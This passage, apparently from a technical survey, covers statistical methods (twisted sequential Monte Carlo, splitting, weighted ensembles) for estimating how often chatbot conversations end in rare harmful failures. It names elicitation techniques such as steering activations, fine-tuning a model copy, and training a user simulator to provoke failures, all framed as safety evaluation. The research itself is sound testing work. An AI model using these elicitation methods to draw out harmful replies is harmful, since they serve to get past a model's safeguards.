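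Unbiasedness lets a tester put a lower confidence bound on p from a single run. Estimates are never negative and average p, so at most one run in 20 can give an estimate of 20p or more; otherwise those runs alone would push the average above p. A tester who gets an estimate of 10⁻⁴ can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is above 5 × 10⁻⁶, however bad the twist was. In a safety evaluation, the tester mostly wants to know that p is not large, but unbiasedness gives no comparable upper bound, because almost all runs may give estimates far below p.

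Unbiased estimates are also useful when many are added together. If a tester does a small run for each of 10,000 user profiles, each estimate will be noisy, but the independent errors tend to cancel in the total. If a method's estimates were 30 percent low for every profile, the total would also be 30 percent low.

A better twist makes zero estimates rarer, but the estimates usually remain skewed. The estimate is a product of many averages, so its logarithm is a sum of many small errors and tends toward a normal distribution. Bréhier and colleagues describe an idealized case of splitting in which the estimate divided by p has a log-normal distribution in the limit. If the logarithm has standard deviation s, the median estimate is p × e^(−s²/2). For s = 2, the median is 14 percent of p, 84 percent of runs give estimates below p, and reducing the relative error to 10 percent requires averaging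 about 5,400 runs.

For the same reason, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased downward. A run that is ten times too low lowers the average logarithm as much as a run that is ten times too high raises it, but the high run has a much larger effect on the average estimate. With s = 2, averaging the logarithms of many runs and converting back gives 0.14p, and adding runs does not correct this. A single estimate of zero makes the average logarithm minus infinity. Testers who report probabilities on a logarithmic scale should average the estimates before taking the logarithm.

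### Failures that no run has sampled

Skew is most dangerous when failures can happen in several ways and the sampler rarely finds one of them. Bréhier and colleagues studied this with a simulated particle moving at random in a landscape with two valleys, connected by an upper and a lower channel. They estimated the probability, on the order of 10⁻⁹, that the particle reaches the far valley before returning to the near one.

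In two million runs of 100 paths each, progress was measured by the particle's horizontal position. In 98 percent of the runs with a nonzero estimate, every successful path used the lower channel, and the estimates averaged 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In another 0.08 percent of these runs, every successful path used the upper channel, and the estimates averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times higher. That 0.08 percent accounted for roughly three quarters of the overall average.

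A tester with only 100 runs would have a 92 percent chance of seeing none of them. In that case, the runs would agree on the lower channel, and their average would probably be well below the true value.

Measuring progress by distance from the starting point worked much better. About half of the nonzero runs used each channel, and the two groups gave similar estimates. However, 19 percent of runs with this measure returned zero, compared with 1 percent for horizontal position, so a low rate of zeros does not show that a method is reliable.

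The chatbot that sometimes gives reckless advice and sometimes gives careful advice with one wrong dose could produce the same pattern, with nearly every run finding only reckless failures and returning a plausible estimate. Resampling can make this worse because once all the particles descend from one opening, their failures are likely to be of one kind, even if the twist function gives both kinds a fair chance of being sampled.

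The tester cannot detect this problem from the effective sample size, because it is calculated only from the weights of the samples drawn. With the lopsided proposal in the three-reply example, a typical run of 100 samples misses failure B and has an effective sample size of about 50. Calculated from the true variance, the effective sample size is only about 2.4. When B does appear once, its large weight reduces the measured effective sample size to about 2, so a run that contains both kinds of failure looks much worse than one that missed B.

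### Describing the failures

A tester may also want to know how failures happen, such as what share begin with a role-play. The natural estimate is the weighted share among the final particles. It is a ratio of two random quantities, and Zhao and colleagues note that such estimates are biased, unlike the estimate of p.

Suppose failures A and B each account for half of p, and the proposal always produces a failure, but produces A nine times as often as B. With one particle per run, 10 percent of runs end in B, so collecting one failed transcript from each run makes B seem to account for 10 percent of failures. A run that ends in A gives an estimate of 0.56p, and a run that ends in B gives 5p. Weighting each transcript by its run's estimate restores B's correct share of 50 percent over many runs.

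Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the distribution of the final samples and the true distribution of failures is at most half the average absolute relative error of p̂. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, the average error is 0.8 and the distance is 0.4, exactly the limit. If a tester could show that p̂ differs from p by at most 20 percent on average, the average share of any kind of failure among the samples would be off by at most 10 percentage points.

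### How many particles are enough

The same proof gives a sufficient number of particles, again with the base model as the proposal. It depends on the same two quantities as their bound for the samples: C, the largest factor by which one step can raise the true chance of failure, and χ²ₜ, the error of the twisted target after t steps. With K particles, the average relative error of p̂ is at most

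√(C/K) × Σₜ √(1 + χ²ₜ)

where the sum runs over the states before each step. For 20 turns, a factor C of 10, and a χ² of 1 after every turn, an average error of 30 percent takes no more than about 86,000 particles. The true requirement is probably much lower. For the same case, the variance formula given by Fan and colleagues, which holds for large numbers of particles, implies that about 4,100 are enough for a relative error of 30 percent.

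Rarity affects this bound indirectly, by limiting how small C can be. In a conversation that ends in failure, the chance of failure rises from p to 1 over T turns, so at least one turn must multiply it by (1/p)^(1/T) or more. For p = 10⁻⁶, that factor is about 2 if the chance can rise over 20 turns and 1,000 if it must rise within two.

A second result covers individual runs. If the twist is within a factor c of the optimal twist for every prefix, a number of particles proportional to T × c⁴ × C² × log(T/δ) is enough to bring the estimate within 50 percent of p with probability 1 − δ. This number grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. But the tester can't check the condition by sampling, because it has to hold for every prefix, including those the tester has never seen.

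Golowich and colleagues also give a two-part bound for twists that are badly wrong on some failures. The first part shrinks as the number of particles grows, but the second doesn't. The second part is the sum, over all steps, of the share of failures whose probability under the twisted target is too low by more than a chosen factor M. Raising M reduces this share but increases the number of particles needed to shrink the first part. So if the twist makes a kind of failure a thousand times too unlikely, either it counts toward the second part or the first part requires about a thousand times as many particles.

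The average error can also be small even when rare errors are very large. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which the true chance of success never changes, but the twist doubles at every step for one rare opening and later comes back down. The χ² stays below 2 throughout, but the variance of the running product of weights reaches at least (2^⌊T/2⌋ − 2)/K. With 40 steps and 1,000 particles, that bound exceeds 1,000, although the product averages only about 2. This result concerns the running product rather than the final estimate, but it shows why Golowich and colleagues had to work with the average error instead of the variance.

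If the twist is wrong by a constant factor, any method that selects particles without looking ahead needs more particles as texts get longer. The proven minimum grows extremely slowly, by less than the logarithm of the length. A variant that uses rejection draws a step from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to the rise in the twist. With a nearly perfect twist, this variant needs only a few particles even for long texts, although each accepted step may take many attempts.

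In the experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote texts of up to 64 tokens with 32 particles. Sampling errors were larger when the twists were less accurate and when the single-step increases were larger, as the theory predicts. But sequential Monte Carlo still used the twist effectively, even though the χ² values were often far larger than the number of particles. The bounds are therefore more useful for understanding what makes a problem hard than for choosing the number of particles, K.

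### Checking an estimate

The simplest check is to repeat the whole run with new random draws. Fan and colleagues used eight independent runs of 512 particles each and calculated the standard error from the spread of the eight estimates. If s is the standard deviation across R runs, the standard error of their average is s/√R. With eight runs, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 2.36 standard errors.

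This interval assumes that the average of the runs roughly follows a bell curve, which is not true for strongly skewed estimates. In the example with 1,000 uninformed particles, there is a 99.2 percent probability that all eight runs return zero, and the interval then has zero width. Bréhier and colleagues call a milder form of this effect "apparent bias". With too few runs, the measured variance is far below the true variance, and confidence intervals from different versions of an unbiased method fail to overlap. In their example, a tester would need about 3,700 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one upper-channel run.

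They use this as a test. Since every progress measure gives an unbiased estimate of the same probability, if the averages clearly disagree, at least one of them needs more runs. At a lower temperature, where the event was even rarer, the intervals did not overlap even after six million runs with each of three measures. For a chatbot, a tester could train two twists on different data or with different losses and compare their estimates. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because both twists might have missed the same kind of failure.

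Another check is to apply the method to an event whose probability is known. A tester could modify the chatbot so that at each of three turns it independently uses that turn's code word with probability 1/100, and have the judge flag any conversation that contains all three words. The true probability of this planted failure is 10⁻⁶, and the training procedure should not be given the pattern in advance. Golowich and colleagues built a related test from two prompts. The base distribution is the model's output under one prompt, and the potential is the ratio of a text's probability under the other prompt to its probability under the first. The optimal twist is then known exactly at every token, and the quantity being estimated equals 1.

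Tests with a known answer are good at exposing errors in the weights or the resampling code. They are weaker evidence that the method will find real failures, which may give the twist function fewer early signs. If a tester plants ten different kinds of failure and the method finds them all, it might miss up to 26 percent of real kinds, at 95 percent confidence, even if real failures are exactly as hard to find as the planted ones.

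Zhao and colleagues offer a check on the actual failure, using what they call bidirectional bounds. The lower bound is the average of log p̂ over ordinary runs, which is at or below log p because taking the logarithm biases the estimate downward. The upper bound requires one failed conversation drawn at random from the true distribution of failures. The tester runs the algorithm again with one of the K particles reserved for this conversation. At each step, the tester extends that particle with the conversation's own next words, and each resampling keeps at least one copy of it. The other K − 1 particles proceed as usual. The upper bound is the average of log p̂ over these runs, which is at or above log p.

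The upper bound works because reserving a place multiplies the probability of each run by p̂/p, where p̂ is that run's estimate. High estimates therefore become more common, and the average of 1/p̂ over runs with a reserved place is at most 1/p. A single such run gives the guarantee that was missing earlier, that p is below 20p̂ with 95 percent confidence.

For the 1,000 uninformed particles, the lower bound on p is zero and the upper bound is about 0.001, so the tester can see that the run has revealed very little about p. With a good twist, the two bounds are nearly equal. Zhao and colleagues show that the gap between them also limits how far the distribution of the algorithm's samples can be from the distribution of true failures, measured by the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions.

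The exact example can also expose a missed kind of failure. If that kind accounts for half of p, each exact example has an even chance of belonging to it, and five examples have a 97 percent chance of including at least one. The twist's value for such a conversation is much too low, so the conversation's weights are very large and the upper bound rises far above the lower one. However, Golowich and colleagues point out that the bounds are sure to be tight only when the algorithm is already accurate. A wide gap shows that something is wrong but leaves p uncertain.

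As in training a twist, each exact example takes a million ordinary conversations on average when p = 10⁻⁶. A failure found through red-teaming can't replace an exact example, since it may be unlike the failures that occur by chance. One of the sampler's own failures can't either, since it will usually be of a kind to which the twist already assigns high values. With either substitute, the upper bound could fall below the true probability, most likely when the sampler has missed a kind of failure.

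## From tokens to conversation turns

When Zhao and colleagues compared sequential Monte Carlo with importance sampling on toxic stories, each story was 10 tokens long. A conversation of 20 turns can run to thousands of tokens written by two models, and the tester may have access to the chatbot only through a company's interface. Treating a whole turn as one step makes the method usable in this setting, but it rules out the twist-induced proposal, which produced much of the gain in the token-level tests.

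### The weight for a whole turn

Write s for the starting state, uₜ for the user's message at turn t, aₜ for the chatbot's reply, and hₜ for everything up to the end of turn t, including s. The base distribution is then

p₀(x) = p(s) ∏ₜ p_user(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) p_bot(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) splits conversations between user and chatbot in the same way. In practice, each model receives only part of the history. For example, the simulator gets the user profile, and the chatbot gets the system prompt and its own stored memory.

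Suppose the tester samples both models normally. The proposal for turn t is then p_user × p_bot, which is also the base probability of the turn, so the two cancel in the weight:

wₜ = ψₜ(hₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(hₜ₋₁)

As before, ψ₀ is 1 and the judge's verdict φ replaces the twist at the last turn. The tester only has to draw replies and restart conversations from a saved point, so the method works for a chatbot whose interface does not return token probabilities. It also works for a chatbot that reasons privately before it answers, because the tester does not need to compute the probability of a reply, which would require summing over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

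*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of weight for AI agents that act in several steps. The weight is the exponential of the sum of the change in a learned value function and any reward received along the way. If the only reward comes at the end, the exponential of the value function is a twist.

### Choosing among candidate turns

The twist-induced proposal needs a twist value for every possible next step. Computing all of these values is infeasible when each step is a whole turn, because a 200-token reply has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible token sequences.

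A substitute is to draw M candidate replies c₁, …, c_M from the chatbot, compute the twist value of each, and pick one with probability proportional to its value. The weight is then the candidates' mean twist value divided by the old one:

wₜ = [(1/M) Σⱼ ψₜ(cⱼ)] / ψₜ₋₁

Suppose the old twist value is 0.01 and four candidates have values of 0.002, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.012, so the weight is 0.012 / 0.01 = 1.2 whichever candidate the tester picks. If the tester picks in proportion to the twist values, the last candidate has an 83 percent chance of selection, and its expected weight is 0.83 × 1.2 = 1. If the tester instead picks uniformly at random and divides the chosen candidate's twist value by the old one, the last candidate has a 25 percent chance of selection and a weight of 4, so its expected weight is also 1. Picking in proportion to the twist values but using the weight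 of 4 would raise its expected weight to 3.3.

To see that the estimate stays unbiased, let f be any quantity calculated from the new prefix. The sum of the candidates' twist values appears in the weight and, as a divisor, in the selection probabilities, so it cancels:

E[wₜ f(chosen)] = E[(1/M) Σⱼ ψₜ(cⱼ) f(cⱼ)] / ψₜ₋₁ = Σ_c p₀(c) ψₜ(c) f(c) / ψₜ₋₁

Here p₀(c) is the probability of reply c given the conversation so far. The result is the same as for ordinary sampling. When f is ψ*ₜ/ψₜ, the result is ψ*ₜ₋₁/ψₜ₋₁, the ratio the particle had before the turn, so the expected balance in the earlier proof is unchanged. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2015), in *Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, call a sample with this property properly weighted. They prove that sequential Monte Carlo built from such samples converges at the usual rate as the number of particles grows, even if M stays fixed.

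However, each candidate still has to be generated. In the drift example, optimal twists with the base proposal needed about 6,800 particles for a relative error of 10 percent. With 100 candidates per particle at each turn, the same variance formula gives about 68 particles, which still means generating 6,800 candidates every turn. With imperfect twists, K particles with M candidates each give a noisier estimate than K × M ordinary particles, because discarding all but one candidate per particle adds noise.

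Candidates are therefore useful mainly when generating several replies to one prefix takes less computation than generating replies to several different prefixes. The simulator writes only one message for all M replies, and the tester has fewer conversations to store and copy. The tester can also vary M between turns. Most of the variance in the drift example comes from the last turn, so using one candidate at the first turn, two at the second and five at the third reduces the total to about 14,300 simulated turns, compared with about 20,400 for ordinary particles and about 17,000 for naive Monte Carlo.

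This method can't make a rare reply more likely to appear among the candidates. If one reply in 1,000 moves the conversation toward failure, ten candidates include such a reply only about 1 percent of the time. A token-level proposal can make such replies more likely, but it needs the chatbot's token probabilities. A tester who has them could run a separate token-level sampler inside each turn. This inner sampler would return one reply and an unbiased estimate of the average twist value over the chatbot's ordinary replies, which would replace the candidates' mean twist value in the weight. Naesseth and colleagues show that nesting samplers this way is valid, and they apply it to a climate model with 1,056 dimensions.

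### Failure at any turn

Many tests count a conversation as failed if any reply is harmful. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests eight models on conversations where users say they intend to treat themselves, uses this definition for conversations with three user messages. It also measures how often a model returns to safe answers after an unsafe one. A judge that looked only at the last reply would miss failures that were followed by a safe final answer.

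Keeping a failed conversation among the particles wastes effort, since nothing that follows can change the verdict. The tester can record the failure and remove the particle instead. Let R be the product of the average weights from all earlier turns. If a particle fails for the first time at turn t, the tester adds

R / (K ψₜ₋₁)

to a running total and gives the particle a weight of zero. The other particles continue with the usual weights, and their twist values now predict a first failure at a later turn. With 1,000 particles, R = 0.02 and a previous twist value of 0.05, one failure adds 0.0004.

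The final total is an unbiased estimate of p because the amount added at turn t is, on average, the probability that the first failure occurs at that turn, and a conversation can have only one first failure. Adding up the probability of a failure at each turn, whether or not it is the first, would give only an upper bound on p, as *TRACE* shows, because a conversation that fails three times would count three times.

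The running total also shows how risk grows with the length of the conversation, since its value after five turns estimates the chance of failure within five turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) draws a similar curve from ordinary samples. It defines failure as the first turn whose safety score falls below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and multiplies the fractions of conversations that survive each turn. It treats conversations still safe after ten turns as censored, meaning their time of failure is unknown.

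Users also leave at different times, so the simulator needs a way to end the conversation, and the probability that it does so is part of the base distribution. When a conversation ends, the tester uses the same bookkeeping, adding the conversation's verdict times R/(Kψₜ₋₁) to the total and setting its weight to zero. The tester can instead keep finished conversations in the pool while the others continue, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does for texts of different lengths. The overall scale of the twist then matters, because a finished failure has a value of exactly 1. If the twist values of unfinished conversations are all a hundred times too low, resampling will fill the pool with copies of finished ones.

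### Steering the simulated user

The simulator often runs on the tester's own computers, so its token probabilities may be available even when the chatbot's are not. The tester can then let a steered simulator, q_user, write messages that lead to failure more often, while still sampling the chatbot normally. The weight becomes

wₜ = [p_user(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) / q_user(uₜ | hₜ₋₁)] × ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁

Both probabilities have to be known for every message. Without them, the tester can still choose among candidate messages from the ordinary simulator.

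A model trained to provoke failures could serve as q_user, but the importance weights might be extremely uneven. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* reports average success rates of 45, 19 and 77 percent on three tasks after a few thousand queries. But the training did not penalize the model for departing from a reference model, so it may write some messages that an ordinary user simulator almost never would. If each token of a 40-token message is ten times less likely under the ordinary simulator than under the trained model, the message multiplies the weight by 10⁻⁴⁰, and any failure that follows adds practically nothing to the estimate.

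The effects of milder steering can still compound over a conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove, for a related kind of mismatch between simulators, that if the probability ratio has a variance of at least η at every turn, the variance of the product over T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. Resampling between turns can limit this growth, which also appeared in the earlier twenty-step example.

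Steering the starting state is easier because it doesn't require a language model's probabilities. A tester who made the list of user profiles knows the probability p(s) of each profile s. The tester can instead draw profiles with probability q(s), which is higher for risky profiles, and multiply the first weight by p(s)/q(s).

The profiles should contain only what is true before the conversation starts. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate why with a shopping assistant that chose at random between an item that 80 percent of users would buy and one that 20 percent would buy. Half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If a simulator is trained on labels taken from those outcomes, it still produces a purchase rate of 50 percent for a new assistant that always offers the better item, although the true rate is 80 percent. A profile such as "user who ends up with dangerous advice" would similarly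 build an old chatbot's failures into the base distribution. The weights can't correct this, because they are calculated on the assumption that the base distribution is correct.

### Copying memory and tools

For a text-only chatbot, copying a conversation means copying the transcript. A chatbot with stored memory or tools may also change notes, files or a database, and each copy of the conversation needs its own version of them. If two copies share one memory, a note from one conversation can influence the other. The next reply is then no longer drawn from the base distribution given that conversation's own history, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies.

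*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save an agent's local and remote state together at a chosen point between tool calls, then restore it later or start an isolated branch from it while the original continues. Resampling requires this kind of branch. A test would have to simulate things outside the tester's control, such as a live website or an email the agent has already sent, because they are harder to copy.

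*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) warns that copying too little state can corrupt the branches, while copying everything takes too many resources. In its preliminary results, saving 1 GB of memory and files took 1.46 seconds with a purpose-built tool and 8.84 seconds with a standard one. A run with 1,000 particles and 20 turns could need 10,000 copies if half of the particles were replaced at every turn. Made one after another, those copies would take about 4 hours with the purpose-built tool and about 25 hours with the standard one. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports the same bottleneck for agents that explore alternatives. When they must restore files and restart a tool to go back, they try fewer options or use a lot of time and memory. If copying is slow, a tester should therefore resample at only a few turns.

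### Keeping enough user profiles

Resampling also reduces the number of distinct starting states. Suppose 1,000 particles start with 1,000 different profiles and their weights are always equal. Multinomial resampling after each of 20 turns would leave only about 90 of the profiles, by chance alone. Unequal weights would usually leave fewer. Systematic resampling would keep all of them if the weights were equal, but it also drops profiles when the weights differ.

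*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves, under certain conditions, that the expected number of steps back to the particles' common ancestor grows in proportion to the number of particles, K. *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) gives an upper limit proportional to K log K. Doubling the number of particles therefore roughly doubles the number of turns for which several profiles survive.

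The overall estimate remains unbiased as profiles disappear, but a pooled run says little about the risk for each kind of user. The alternative is to run the algorithm separately for each profile and combine the results:

p̂ = Σₛ p(s) p̂ₛ

Running each profile separately keeps every profile and gives an estimate for each one, but it can waste a lot of computation. Suppose one of 100 equally common profiles has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the other 99 each have 10⁻⁶. About 91 percent of failures then come from the first profile, but separate runs of equal size would use 99 percent of the computation on the others. A pooled run could quickly move most of its particles to the first profile.

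That works only if the twist's values are comparable across profiles. In separate runs, a twist that is ten times too low throughout one profile does no harm because the error cancels. In a pooled run, the same error makes particles with that profile ten times less likely to survive the first resampling. Separate runs are therefore safer when the twist is new or the tester needs to protect a small group of users. A pooled run suits a tester who has a well-tested twist and wants a single overall estimate. A tester could also start with small separate runs and then give more particles to the profiles that contribute most to the error in the overall estimate.

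If there are too many profiles to test them all, the tester has to sample some. Sampling 20 of the 100 profiles in the example leaves an 80 percent chance of missing the dangerous one, and no number of particles in the other runs would make up for that.

### A classifier as the twist

The most direct twist for turns is a classifier that predicts from a conversation prefix whether the conversation will eventually fail. To train it, the tester runs conversations to the end and labels every prefix of each one with the judge's verdict on the full conversation.

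Because failures are scarce, the training set will usually contain a much larger share of them than the base distribution does. The tester should then use the classifier's odds as the twist instead of its probability, as in SIXO. If half of the training examples are failures and the classifier gives two prefixes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, their odds are 9 and 99. The second prefix is about 11 times as likely to lead to a rare failure, although its classifier probability is only 10 percent higher. Fan and colleagues use a balanced classifier in a similar way for molecules. They may also raise its output to a power of 1 or more, which widens differences that are too small.

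Differences in length can make such a classifier look much better than it is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a near-perfect result in a diagnostic test of its risk score, but notes that the risky conversations had three turns and the harmless ones had one, so counting turns would have separated them perfectly. The same could happen to a twist if failed conversations stop at the failure and harmless ones continue. Comparing only prefixes with the same number of turns avoids this.

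Early turns may contain little information about the outcome. *PsychoPass* (2026) tried to predict which multi-turn attacks on a chatbot would succeed, and its classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.65 from the first four of six turns. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random successful attack above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the log-odds in the two groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, resampling with a twist this accurate would increase the share of particles that will end in a rare failure by only about 35 percent. An AUROC of 0.95 would multiply that share by more than 200.

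*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise found that models' internal states separate harmful from harmless conversations less well in early turns than in later ones. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) is more encouraging, because in most failing conversations its monitor gave a warning several turns before the first inconsistent answer. But all three studies concern deliberate attacks, and failures in ordinary use may give fewer or different early signs.

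A tester could also estimate a prefix's value by simulating continuations. *CollabLLM* (2025) values a chatbot's reply by continuing the conversation with a user simulator, simulating only a limited number of turns to save computation. For a failure with probability 10⁻⁵, almost every set of continuations would contain no failures, so the estimated value would be zero, and using zero as the twist would bias the estimate of the failure probability. This approach therefore needs a graded score with a small positive minimum.

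Asking a language model to rate the prefix requires no training data, but it worked poorly for Hwang and colleagues. On simulated science tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, resampling with prompted ratings scored 0.506, compared with 0.533 for taking the best of 15 attempts and 0.597 for resampling with a trained value function. Training the value function on a cheaper model's attempts may work better. On a shopping task with GPT-4.1-mini, resampling with a value function trained on a small open model's attempts scored 0.467. This was close to the 0.488 achieved by training on GPT-4.1-mini's own attempts, and higher than the 0.403 for the best of 15.

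### What researchers have tested

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have tested turn-by-turn twisted sequential Monte Carlo for estimating how often conversations fail. The weights and candidate method above follow from established theory, but how well they work with a real chatbot and user simulator is unknown.

Agentic Monte Carlo is the closest published method. It ran 15 attempts in parallel in a simulated shop, a science simulator and a crafting game, and resampled at only one or two steps. It needed no token probabilities from the agents. On the science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.673 with this method, compared with 0.616 for the best of 15 ordinary attempts. On the crafting game, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts were too uniformly good to train the value function well, so resampling removed some promising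 ones.

These results show that a learned value function can guide a model through an interface that hides its probabilities. They are weak evidence about rare failures, because the method is designed to find a successful attempt and favors success only mildly. With a final reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the paper's default settings, a prefix certain to succeed gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one certain not to. If "success" meant a chatbot failure, prefixes with failure chances of 0.0001 and 0.01 would get weights that differ by 1.7 percent, whereas the optimal twist values for estimating the failure probability would differ by a factor of 100.

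*NeSyFS* (2026) also copies and drops an agent's partial plans, weighting them by a language model's judgment of whether each step makes progress. It uses the surviving plans to choose the agent's next action. Estimating a probability would require dividing out these progress weights at the end, so that only the judge's verdict remained.

Other methods estimate probabilities, but not across turns. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, which uses sequential Monte Carlo to search over prompts and their responses. It sets successively higher severity thresholds and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one to the next, much like multilevel splitting. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues selects among prefixes of one response to a fixed prompt.

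### How researchers measure conversation risk now

Existing measurements of whole conversations either bound the worst case or count failures in a sample. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study the worst case in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They ask how likely a chatbot is to stay safe for k turns if an adversary can make small changes to each user message, up to five characters in the main experiments.

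The simplest lower bound on the probability that a whole conversation stays safe is the product of the lowest probabilities of staying safe at each turn. If that lowest probability is always 0.95, the bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. An improved method groups similar conversation states into clusters and separately bounds the chance of staying safe within a cluster and while moving to another. It also uses a property called safety persistence, which requires a safe conversation to usually keep most of its distance from the unsafe region at the next turn.

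For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the combined method raises the five-turn bound from 0.44 to 0.55. In tests, 88 percent of conversations with small edits stayed safe, as did 78 percent of those with gradually escalating requests. The formal guarantee covers only the small edits. It also requires safety persistence to hold for every safe state, but the experiments estimate persistence from samples.

A bound of 0.55 allows up to 45 percent of conversations to fail, so it cannot show whether the failure probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. A much safer chatbot would get a better bound, but the tester would first have to show that each turn is very unlikely to fail, which is the original counting problem. The worst case is also a different quantity from the average over ordinary users.

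C3LLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates a quantity closer to the one that twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimates. It draws the user messages for each test scenario from a fixed set of 100 queries, using one of several random processes, and GPT-4o is the judge. For each combination of scenario and random process, Wang and colleagues sample 50 sequences and calculate a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of failure.

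The intervals differ widely between models. For chemical and biological scenarios, when each query was similar in meaning to the one before, the median interval was 0.1 to 10.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.8 to 60.7 percent for Mistral Large. The results also support testing whole conversations. In 100 of the 112 chemical and biological specifications for Mistral Large, the lower end of the interval exceeded the failure rate for isolated queries by more than 5 percentage points, though Wang and colleagues caution that the two measures are not directly comparable.

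Fifty samples are too few for rare failures. Even if none of the 50 sequences fails, the interval extends to 7.1 percent.

C3LLM could nevertheless provide a good first test of the turn-level method. In two of its random processes, each new query comes from at most 99 unused ones, with probabilities the tester can calculate. The tester could therefore compute a twist value for every possible query and use the exact twist-induced proposal for the user's turns, while sampling the chatbot's replies normally. For scenarios with failure probabilities around 10⁻³, counting failures in 100,000 ordinary conversations would give a relative error of about 10 percent, which is precise enough to check the new estimates.

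## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo compared with other estimators

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo makes failures more common in its samples by changing the probability of each next step and copying promising prefixes. Some other estimators change the chatbot's weights, while others change only how they allocate samples. The best method depends on how rare the failure is, how the judge scores it and how much access the tester has to the chatbot.

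### What each method changes

Angell and colleagues change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and choosing a token. They collect safe and unsafe examples, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector while the model writes makes harmful replies more common. Three settings control how far this proposal departs from the original model: the strength of the vector, the share of the original probabilities mixed back in at each token, and the point in the reply at which the original model takes over. The importance weight stays fixed from that point on, which helps with long replies. Angell and colleagues tune the settings on 10 percent of the queries and use the same proposal for all queries.

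In Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues train the weights of a copy of the model so that it produces the failure more often. They use a differentiable substitute score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and a penalty that limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities move from the original model's. The penalty grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven and weaker when they are more even than necessary. After 300 rounds of 128 samples, they freeze the copy and use it as an ordinary importance-sampling proposal.

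Weighted ensemble sampling changes only how samples are allocated. At regular checkpoints, it groups similar prefixes and gives each group about the same number of samples. All N samples start with a weight of 1/N. If a group with a total weight of 0.001 gets 100 samples, each new copy has a weight of 0.00001. The group's total weight stays the same, so the final weights of the failing texts add up to an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, even if the grouping is poor.

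*Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples whole texts with a Markov chain, a random process in which each text is a modified version of the last. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a preference for high scores. Several chains with different strengths of preference together cover the range from ordinary texts to extreme ones, and a statistical procedure combines them into estimates for the original model.

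RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, changes the prompts. It represents test cases as points in a continuous space with a known distribution, and gives each a margin that falls to zero at the chosen severity. It then lowers the margin in stages, as in multilevel splitting. This estimates the probability that a test case drawn from the distribution reaches that severity, not the probability that a given prompt leads to a failure.

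In an early study, *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) also varied the input. They estimated how often a random input would make one particular token the model's most likely next token. They compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it into the tail. Importance sampling performed best, followed by extrapolation and then counting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later applied multilevel splitting to a similar problem. This method moves the copied samples at random through the model's activation space, using gradients to choose promising directions.

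Jones and colleagues also extrapolate, but from a small set of prompts to the much larger number that users will send. They measure each prompt's risk and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the highest risk among many more prompts. If a share s of prompts has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

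This forecast needs a risk estimate for each prompt, so it complements a sampling method. Jones and colleagues avoided the sampling by using the probability of one fixed harmful text in place of the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues relied on their own importance-sampling estimates. They used 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict how risky the worst of the rest would be, and the predictions agreed well with the estimates for those queries.

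### A comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues also ran activation steering and weighted ensemble sampling in the test that produced the poor results for a learned twist described earlier. TinyStories-33M wrote 20 tokens after an opening about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. Each run used 14,336 samples. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering used 10,240 of these for training and 4,096 for the estimate, while weighted ensemble sampling required no training.

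The reference probability, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from 1,048,576 ordinary samples. It corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28 percent.

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
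| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by hidden states, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
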